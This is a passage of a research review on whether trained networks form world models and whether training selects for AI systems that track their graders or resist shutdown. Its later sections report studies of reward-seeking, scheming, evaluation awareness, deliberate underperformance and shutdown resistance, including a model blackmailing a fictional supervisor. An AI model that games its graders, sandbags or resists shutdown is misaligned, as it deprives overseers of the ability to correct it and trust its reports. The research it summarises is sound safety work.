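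Only transfer tests check directly whether the information serves for other tasks, as it must in a world model.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs that it encloses in a line. The training data were lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. Probes could still recover the position of the discs from the model's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board.

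How well a probe works depends on what it is trained to distinguish. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes worked well when they distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, rather than black discs from white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models. The models' board features were very similar, and the researchers could match them to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

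A model can track a game board accurately without having a general rule for how the board changes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that Othello-GPT updates its record of the board with a large number of narrow rules. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, but only if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would use one rule for every line on the board. Enough narrow rules could be just as accurate on the standard board, but most would be no help on a larger one.

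### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts their text must also predict where each line ends. The model receives only a series of numbers that stand for tokens, so it can't see when a line is full as a person can. It has to learn how long each token is, add up the lengths, infer the line width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits.

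In one example, the lines hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. In a matching example, the next word is "tin", which fits. The researchers also rewrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted correct line breaks with high probability at every width.

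A linear probe on an early layer accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the character count. Despite this linear fit, Gurnee and colleagues found that the count follows a twisting curve rather than a single line. The curve runs through six dimensions, which contain 95% of the variation between the average activations for different counts. Ten internal features each respond to a range of counts, much as "place cells" in a mouse's brain respond to particular locations. The count is approximate, since a probe trained to read it was typically off by about five characters.

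Interventions showed that the model uses this count. Deleting the dimensions that represent the count raised the loss sharply when the next token was a line break, but hardly at all otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also worked out much of the calculation. Some of the model's *attention heads*, components that compare one part of a text with another, match the current character count with a slightly larger line width, so they respond when the line is nearly full. One of these heads responds about equally with 5 or 17 characters left, but others have different offsets, and together they give a clear estimate of the space left. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the word it expects next. The same heads work for any line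 width, and the method can extend to text divided by other marks.

This is good evidence that predicting text can give a model an internal structure that tracks something the input never states. Claude 3.5 Haiku had received other training, but line breaks are common in pre-training text, and much smaller models can predict them. Dalla Riva's splitting rule may explain why the model keeps the count. In text with 50-character lines, roughly one token in ten is a line break, so the count affects the loss far more often than a fact about one farm gate would.

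Gurnee and colleagues studied one quantity in one model, a count that concerns the layout of a page rather than the world the text describes. They did not test whether the model could use this count for a new task. Their early attempts with probes made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a structure.

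### Orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough transfer test. Johannes Kepler accurately described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn only to describe them, as Kepler did, or would also learn Newton's law.

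Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planets would not move.

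The transfer test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, examines how the network generalises from a little data:

1. Choose a simple quantity that depends only on a planet's Newtonian state, meaning the relevant masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different quantities.
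5. Check whether orbits in similar states consistently receive similar predictions.

They did not. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network received the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of predictions. It produced a different formula for each of five samples. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered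 Newton's law every time.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. The simple method received each planet's mass directly, but the network could hardly have learned to infer it, because the planets in the main training data were so light compared with their suns that their masses barely affected their orbits. This disadvantage does not explain the whole failure. In the larger test, the network also received the force at two points of every orbit, so it mainly had to learn how the force changes with distance. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it still did not recover the law.

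The five formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions of force, because a program that searches for formulas will always return one, and erratic predictions will probably yield different formulas for different samples. The results show that the network could predict orbits extremely well without organising its information in a way that made force easy to learn, but they do not show that it contains five rival laws of gravity.

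A small test of large language models had similar results. For each of five solar systems, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of their predictions were poor. The prompt did not say the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the quantity as well as calculate it. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this result may no longer hold.

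### What the networks carried over from Othello

Vafa and colleagues also trained five types of network on 20 million Othello games. All of them chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on small datasets in which every board had an arbitrary label. They measured whether the network gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board, and whether it gave different answers for different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on a separate task, judging whether black or white has more discs, for networks with and without earlier training on Othello moves.

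| Network | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers | Disc task, untrained | Disc task, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, it often put some discs in the wrong place, but the board it drew still had the right legal moves. One would expect this from Dalla Riva's theorem, since the training score depended on which moves were legal, and two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction.

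Yet learning to predict moves clearly helped with the disc task, especially for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The legal moves do not determine which player has more discs, so the transformer must have carried over more from move prediction than a list of legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues combine the first two measures into a ratio and report that networks with a stronger bias towards the board do better on new tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. But they omit the signs. Recalculated from their scores for all ten networks, trained and untrained, the correlations between the ratio and accuracy on the three new tasks are almost the same size but negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96). One untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of this, though the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks. For example, the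 RNN was the best of the five at telling boards apart and the worst at the disc task. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how well these networks transfer what they have learned, and the accuracies in the last two columns are better evidence.

A simpler experiment suggests that memory matters. The networks had to track an agent that moves left, moves right or stays still on a short line. With five positions, every network predicted only legal moves, but the transformer had the weakest bias towards the agent's true position. A transformer can look back at the whole sequence for each prediction, whereas the other networks have to compress the past into a memory of fixed size. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem also relies on a system having to summarise its observations before it knows what information it will need. On Othello, though, the networks with a fixed-size memory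 had no consistent advantage.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

If only the score matters, two networks that produce identical outputs should be similar inside, however they came about. Kumar and colleagues compared such pairs, using three networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that turned each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents, and a program produced the next 15 by mutating the parents' networks. Nobody set a target, so a visitor who had been breeding pictures of eggs could switch to teapots if an egg happened to mutate into something like a teapot.

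One of the three networks produces an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a conventional layered network, then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the image by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, the two images looked identical.

The two networks are very different inside. Because the only inputs are pixel coordinates, each unit's response to every possible input can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and individual units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye, whereas in the trained network it distorts the picture. The other two pairs of networks, which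 draw a butterfly and an apple, show the same contrast.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation *fractured*, because the networks represent a single regularity several times, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite *unified* and *factored*. They considered whether combining the trained skull network's units differently might show it to be equally orderly. Regrouping the activations by their main directions of variation helped only a little, and changing the weights in random directions still produced distorted skulls. The disorder also appeared in networks with the most common type of unit.

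The skulls don't refute the view that only the measure of performance matters, though they appear to. The difference between them isn't one between mutation and gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study that set the same kind of evolutionary program to reproduce finished Picbreeder images, with no people choosing. Its networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests similar disorder. This agrees with Whitelam and colleagues' finding that blind mutation can follow the same average path as gradient descent.

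The difference may instead arise because the manner of selection changed what was effectively rewarded along the way. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything like a skull, and later pictures built on it. If every mutation had ruined a network's picture, visitors would have had few attractive offspring to choose from. Picbreeder's visitors therefore selected networks partly for how well they could change, while gradient descent rewarded only the match with one finished picture.

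The comparison covers only three pictures and tiny networks, and it relies largely on visual judgments of how orderly each network is. The pictures came from networks with a compact, orderly solution, so such a solution was certain to exist. Training also covered every pixel the networks had to draw, so they could score well without generalising.

Kumar and colleagues offer weaker evidence for large language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but its answers don't show whether it had learned one general method of adding or enough separate methods to cover both cases.

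### Can gradient descent produce orderly networks?

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that, at least on a small scale, gradient descent finds solutions built from reusable parts when a network's depth and number of connections fall within a narrow range. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a repeat of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures instead of people. The network behind one of the resulting pictures, a skull, was less fractured than networks trained by gradient descent, but no single weight neatly opened the skull's mouth or closed an eye. Selection without a fixed target seems to help, but the selector's preferences also matter.

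Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a penalty to a network's training score when its activations were hard to compress. They measured this with a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct those activations. The penalty favours regular patterns, and networks trained with it to draw Picbreeder images had visibly more orderly activations.

They also measured its effect on division modulo 97, which is related to the clock arithmetic that Ding and colleagues studied. Without the new penalty, a small transformer answered at least 99% of its training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps, but got almost none of the held-out problems right. It reached 99% on those only after about 79,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. In the median run, the penalty reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 12, not counting the computation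 used to train the second network.

In the grokking experiment, a developer who compared checkpoints only on the training problems would have had no reason to prefer step 79,000 to step 1,000, but held-out problems easily distinguished them. The skull networks had no held-out pixels, so no test of their pictures could have distinguished the orderly network from the disorderly one. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) formally describes this situation as two representations that are equivalent on observed data but differ when someone intervenes.

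In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested one practical harm the disorder might cause, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. They fine-tuned networks on one part of the input, first towards a changed pattern and then back to the original, and repeated this many times. They then checked the part they had not trained on.

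The researchers' simplest example is the function y = |x|, whose V-shaped graph is equally steep on both sides of zero. In a network built by hand so that one weight sets the steepness of both sides, training on the right-hand side also changes the left, and changing the right-hand side back restores both. Networks trained from scratch instead gradually lost the left-hand side. The bred Picbreeder networks also forgot substantially less than trained copies with the same output. When the researchers trained new networks to imitate the orderly internal patterns as well as the output, those networks forgot less too, which suggests that the internal organisation itself reduced the forgetting.

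The advantage holds only if the new material fits the regularity that the network already represents and the change is not too large. An orderly network that had learned symmetry would have no such advantage if the new pattern were asymmetrical. Both follow-up studies come from groups that include people who proposed the original hypothesis, so independent tests on larger models would be more convincing.

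### Many examples or many tasks?

The orbit network was trained on 10 million varied solar systems, but its task was always to predict where each planet would be next. For line breaks, Claude 3.5 Haiku also had only one kind of prediction to make, and the variety of line widths favoured a general method of counting over a separate habit for each width. In both cases, varied situations seem to have produced a general solution to the scored task, though the orbit network's solution was of little use for a new task.

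The theorems about competent agents predict this, because they apply to agents that are competent at many different goals in the same environment. The training score also predicts which distinctions a network is at risk of losing, as the confused Othello boards show, but it is a less reliable guide to how the network organises the distinctions it keeps. For example, the orbit network received coordinates that directly determine the distance between a planet and its sun, but its force predictions did not depend on that distance in the right way.

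These comparisons are only suggestive, because the networks differ in size, design and training data as well as in the breadth of their tasks. Kumar and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment. They would train a network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and check whether it begins to represent symmetry once instead of separately for each side. They did not run it, and they note that more examples might just produce more disorder with a lower loss.

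None of these studies compares reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks with reinforcement learning on a wide one. Researchers could make a similar comparison using the orbit simulations. They could train one network only to predict positions, and another of the same size, with the same amount of data, to predict positions, orbital periods and the effect of moving a planet or changing its sun's mass. They could then give both networks the same few examples of gravitational force. If scoring a network on more kinds of prediction favours world models, the second network should need fewer examples to recover how force falls with distance.

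## Does selection favour models that track their scorers or try to persist?

A language model rewarded for writing code can get a higher reward if it guesses which tests the training program runs and writes code to suit them. A network that predicts orbits, by contrast, gains nothing from knowing how researchers calculate its score. If developers keep models for their scores, the scoring process may be the part of the environment most worth modelling. A model that tracked its scorers might also act so that developers keep it. Acting this way would make it more like an organism than anything in the training loss does.

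### Several motives behind one score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2025, asks which *cognitive patterns* will shape a model's behaviour once people are using it. A cognitive pattern is a recurring way in which a network arrives at its outputs, such as checking its arithmetic or agreeing with the user. The behavioral selection model is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For a coding task, a simplified version is a single chain:

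pattern affects the code → code passes the tests → reward is high → training strengthens the pattern → pattern influences the released model → later consequences of that influence.

A pattern is more likely to influence the released model if the actions it causes during training lead to the later steps in this chain. The chain branches at release, because developers may hold back a model that earned high rewards but did badly in their reviews.

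A pattern can aim at any point on the chain, meaning that its outputs would change if the way to reach that point changed. This needn't involve any feeling. Redwood Research's follow-up, *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), describes three families of patterns that would do about equally well in training. *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence over the released model, or at something shortly before it on the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* aim at something that such influence would later make possible, such as power to pursue an unrelated goal. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives that score well together, such as flattering the user and writing code for particular tests.

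If a robot earns a reward whenever a camera on the farm records an open gate, any of these patterns could lead it to open the gate. If someone later leaves a photograph of an open gate beside the camera, a robot that aims at reward may hold the photograph up to the lens, while one with a narrow drive to open gates will keep pushing the gate. A scheming robot will do whichever makes the farmer more likely to keep using it.

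The families score alike, so the score can't determine which of them training produces. Redwood Research says this depends on "implicit priors", meaning everything besides the score that affects which pattern training produces. It suggests that training may favour patterns with one widely applicable goal, because every kind of task can strengthen them.

The replicator equation gives a sense of how large this effect could be. In this equation, the logarithm of a behaviour's odds grows at a rate equal to its advantage in reward. Suppose that working out what the grader will check adds 0.01 to the reward on every task, while a narrower trick adds 0.1 on only one task in a hundred, or 0.001 on average. The first behaviour would go from one use in a thousand to one in two in about 690 units of time. The trick would take about 6,900 to become as common on its own kind of task.

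This assumes that practice on one kind of task strengthens the general habit on all the others. Without that transfer, the trick would spread ten times faster than the general habit on the kind of task the trick applies to. The general habit may also lose its advantage as the model gets better at the tasks, since a model that reliably writes correct code gains little by guessing what the tests check.

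Schemers also have a single goal, but they have to check whether scoring well still serves it. In training it always does, so the check never changes what the model does and may gradually disappear, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research concedes that a similar argument counts against patterns that seek influence in ways other than scoring well in training.

### Patterns that seek to be kept

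Fitness-seekers differ in how much they would sacrifice to remain in use. Some would seek only a high *return* on a single action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less. They would gain nothing by protecting a reward already received. Others would seek reward for the whole task. An *influence-seeker* would give up reward if doing so made it more likely to shape what the released model does.

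| What the pattern aims at | What it does if taking a high reward now would lead developers to remove it |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | Takes the reward |
| Influence over the released model | Gives up the reward |
| A later goal that requires influence | Usually gives up the reward |
| A mixture of narrower things | Follows whichever habits the situation triggers |

Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers. Developers would give a model real control over its own weights and training in an isolated setting, and tell it that it has this control. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum, even if this exposes it, whereas an influence-seeker would decline to do so.

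Influence-seekers are the closest counterpart in this theory to an organism that acts to stay alive, although they would preserve a pattern in the weights. Redwood Research thinks developers could produce them by accident. If developers keep retraining until no test catches a reward-seeker, they may end up with a pattern that avoids being caught. Eicher's simulation showed how selection can favour harmful beliefs that look good. Unlike those beliefs, an influence-seeker would act to make itself look better.

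Redwood Research describes these as idealised cases and says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. Real models would probably have mixed motives, and even a small concern for long-term goals could matter. A wish for immediate reward gives a model no reason to preserve itself, but if the model reflected on its motives, its concern for long-term goals might override that wish. "Reward" may also have no clear meaning once training is over. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that motives could change during use as copies of a model share memories or continue to learn. The behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, so even a correct account of which motives training favours might not describe a model's motives months later.

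### Can models tell a test from ordinary use?

A model that tracks its scorers should at least be able to recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best results as an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on *agentic* transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

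Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, 746 transcripts and questions chosen to suit each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

The choice of transcripts may explain part of this. About 24% of the tests were agentic, compared with 44% of the ordinary use, so a model that rated every chat as more test-like than every agentic transcript would score 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that which model wrote an ordinary transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Every family of judging models rated Claude's transcripts as more like ordinary use. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a score of 0.89.

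Whether larger models are better at recognising evaluations is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights and found that evaluation awareness increased regularly with size, but it left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen 2.5 and found that probes on the activations did best at 3 billion weights and worst at 7 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion weights to 0.586 at 27 billion. The newest commercial models may do better because of their training rather than their size.

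Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what a model can recognise when prompted. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked at what models write unprompted. In September 2025 they reported on an experimental training run from the development of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI analysed the run further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, before any safety training, and included no training on alignment tasks. Even so, the share of responses to alignment tests whose written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero for responses to capability tests.

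A broader kind of reasoning, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, increased on both sorts of test. It covers any reasoning about graders or monitors that the task doesn't mention, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Metagaming increased even in one alignment test where the model's reasoning didn't get longer overall, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase.

Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being tested. In one version of a quiz, the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, and in another it learned that a low score would. Its reasoning about being tested increased substantially only in the first version, where answering well conflicted with being deployed. This fits the idea that training encourages reasoning about scorers where it could change the best action. However, in many of the alignment tests, the model's rate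 of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before, even though it reasoned more about being tested.

Later training reduced metagaming much more on one test than on another. On a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of the experimental run to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet say whether the model stopped reasoning about graders on this test or stopped writing the reasoning down. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, with confirmed cases in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses.

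### Do beliefs about the grader change behaviour?

A model could mention its grader and then do what it would have done anyway. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what a model believes:

1. They wrote two sets of fictional documents. One described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other swapped these preferences.
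2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
3. They put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often the copies broke the promise.

They used fine-tuning because a model might not believe a strange claim about its grader in a prompt, or might take the claim as a sign that it was being tested and answer accordingly.

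With an early checkpoint from the o3 run, the copy that had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, while the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty did so 24% of the time. With a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of its gap came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. That copy mostly kept its promises even though its documents also described OpenAI's leaders as preferring task completion.

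Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison with arbitrary preferences about code, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. The effect changed much less when the documents set two parties against each other with no grader involved. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after researchers trained it to cheat on tests.

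These o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and the trend varied between tests, so the figures do not describe the released o3. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for a later purpose. But it does show that a model's beliefs about its grader can change how it acts, which detecting those beliefs with a probe would not show.

The experiment also resembles a transfer test, because the copies learned about the grader from documents and then used that information on tasks that were not in the documents. So they had something like a world model of the grader, although it covered only a few preferences. The early checkpoint could presumably learn from the documents too, so training on a reward may have increased the model's tendency to *use* such information more than its ability to acquire it.

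*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found a similar trend in a simpler setting, where capabilities training made a model favour hints about reward over direct instructions. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model had obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model was taking into account both how the score was calculated and the possibility that a person would check it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the behaviour of OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked.

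### What models do when they face shutdown

Evidence that models track their scorers doesn't show that they try to stay in use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the studies that come closest to testing whether they do. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 67% of runs when the prompt clarified that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, and in 2% when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

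Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in 2025 that unclear instructions explained some of these results. The models had been told to finish the problems, but not how to go about shutting down. When the team explained this to three leading models, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, that explanation should have made them resist more.

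Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks the evidence supports little more. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task with nothing harmful at stake, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. Thorstad also points out that most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

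Confusion about how to comply does not explain the results of OpenAI's quiz as easily. In one version, a high score would lead to a loss of abilities and prevent deployment. Misaligned actions in that version, mostly deliberately poor answers, rose from 1.7% of responses at the end of the experimental run to 10.8% in the released o3. OpenAI says concern about the consequences for deployment or capabilities seems to explain at least part of this behaviour, which persisted when researchers varied the test in many ways. But most responses were not misaligned, and the quiz itself mentioned deployment.

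### Where the resistance could come from

Test design clearly accounts for some of the resistance. A model that continues with its assigned problems after a shutdown warning may be following the earlier of two conflicting instructions. Models can also often recognise tests, and one that recognises a shutdown test may behave as it thinks the researchers want, which could exaggerate or conceal a tendency to resist. However, the design of the mathematics test does not explain why a plain request to comply worked on GPT-5 while Grok 4 still resisted most of the time.

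A model may also resist shutdown because it needs to keep running to finish its task. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes this precise. In the theorem, an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Given some standard assumptions about rational choice, the agent will try to prevent the press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running to what it expects if it is shut down.

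Suppose a robot values finishing its work at 10 points and an early shutdown at 2. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, the farmer will press it with probability 0.5. If it hides the button, the probability falls to 0.1. Leaving the button alone gives an average of 6 points and hiding it gives 9.2, so the robot hides it. In this calculation, the robot's own existence has value only as a means of finishing the work.

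Thornley's theorem assumes that the robot cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. If the robot disliked interfering by more than 3.2 points, it would leave the button alone. Thorstad makes a similar point with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he has found but drops it when told to. Task usefulness therefore predicts that a clear instruction to accept shutdown should reduce resistance in any model that gives enough weight to instructions. The results for o3 and GPT-5 fit this prediction, which would imply that Grok 4 gives such instructions less weight.

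Imitation is another plausible source. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, in which people plead for their lives and fictional computers refuse to be switched off. The blackmail experiment resembled a thriller, with a secret affair, a deadline and a threatened machine, so blackmail may have been a likely way for the story to continue. Developers' choices need not have favoured this behaviour, since a model could learn it by predicting text about organisms that did face selection pressure. Imitation explains the mathematics test less well, because that test offered little drama and the resistance ended when there was a threat of being wiped and replaced, a common theme in such stories.

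There is much less support for the idea that selection favours persistence, with models resisting shutdown because doing so helped earlier models to last. Almost no training signal rewards continued existence itself. Neither the pre-training loss nor the reward for a task depends on whether the model will still be in service next month. Redwood Research notes that training performance reflects only the immediate consequences of a model's actions, so many fitness-seekers would not care about events years away.

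Shutdown in these studies also ends only one run of a model. The weights remain on disk, and the same model may be serving thousands of other users. A tendency to preserve the weights would therefore give a model little reason to keep one mathematics session going. Retirement affects the whole model, but developers usually build its successors first, so a model that delayed its retirement would rarely pass on the tendency to do so.

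Release decisions probably select against open resistance. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it overstepped its permissions, and a model that openly resisted its operators would presumably do worse in such a review. Reviewers can't reliably detect resistance that a model conceals, so influence-seekers could still pass. Such models would also fit Hendrycks's expectation that competition favours selfish traits. But the shutdown studies provide no particular evidence of them, since a model that blackmails its supervisor in a test has failed to avoid notice.

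Training could favour persistence if developers scored models over longer periods. If a company rewarded an agent for a shop's total sales over a calendar year, and replacing the agent in March ended its reward, training would favour behaviour that kept it in service until December. The agent would still get no reward for lasting into January.
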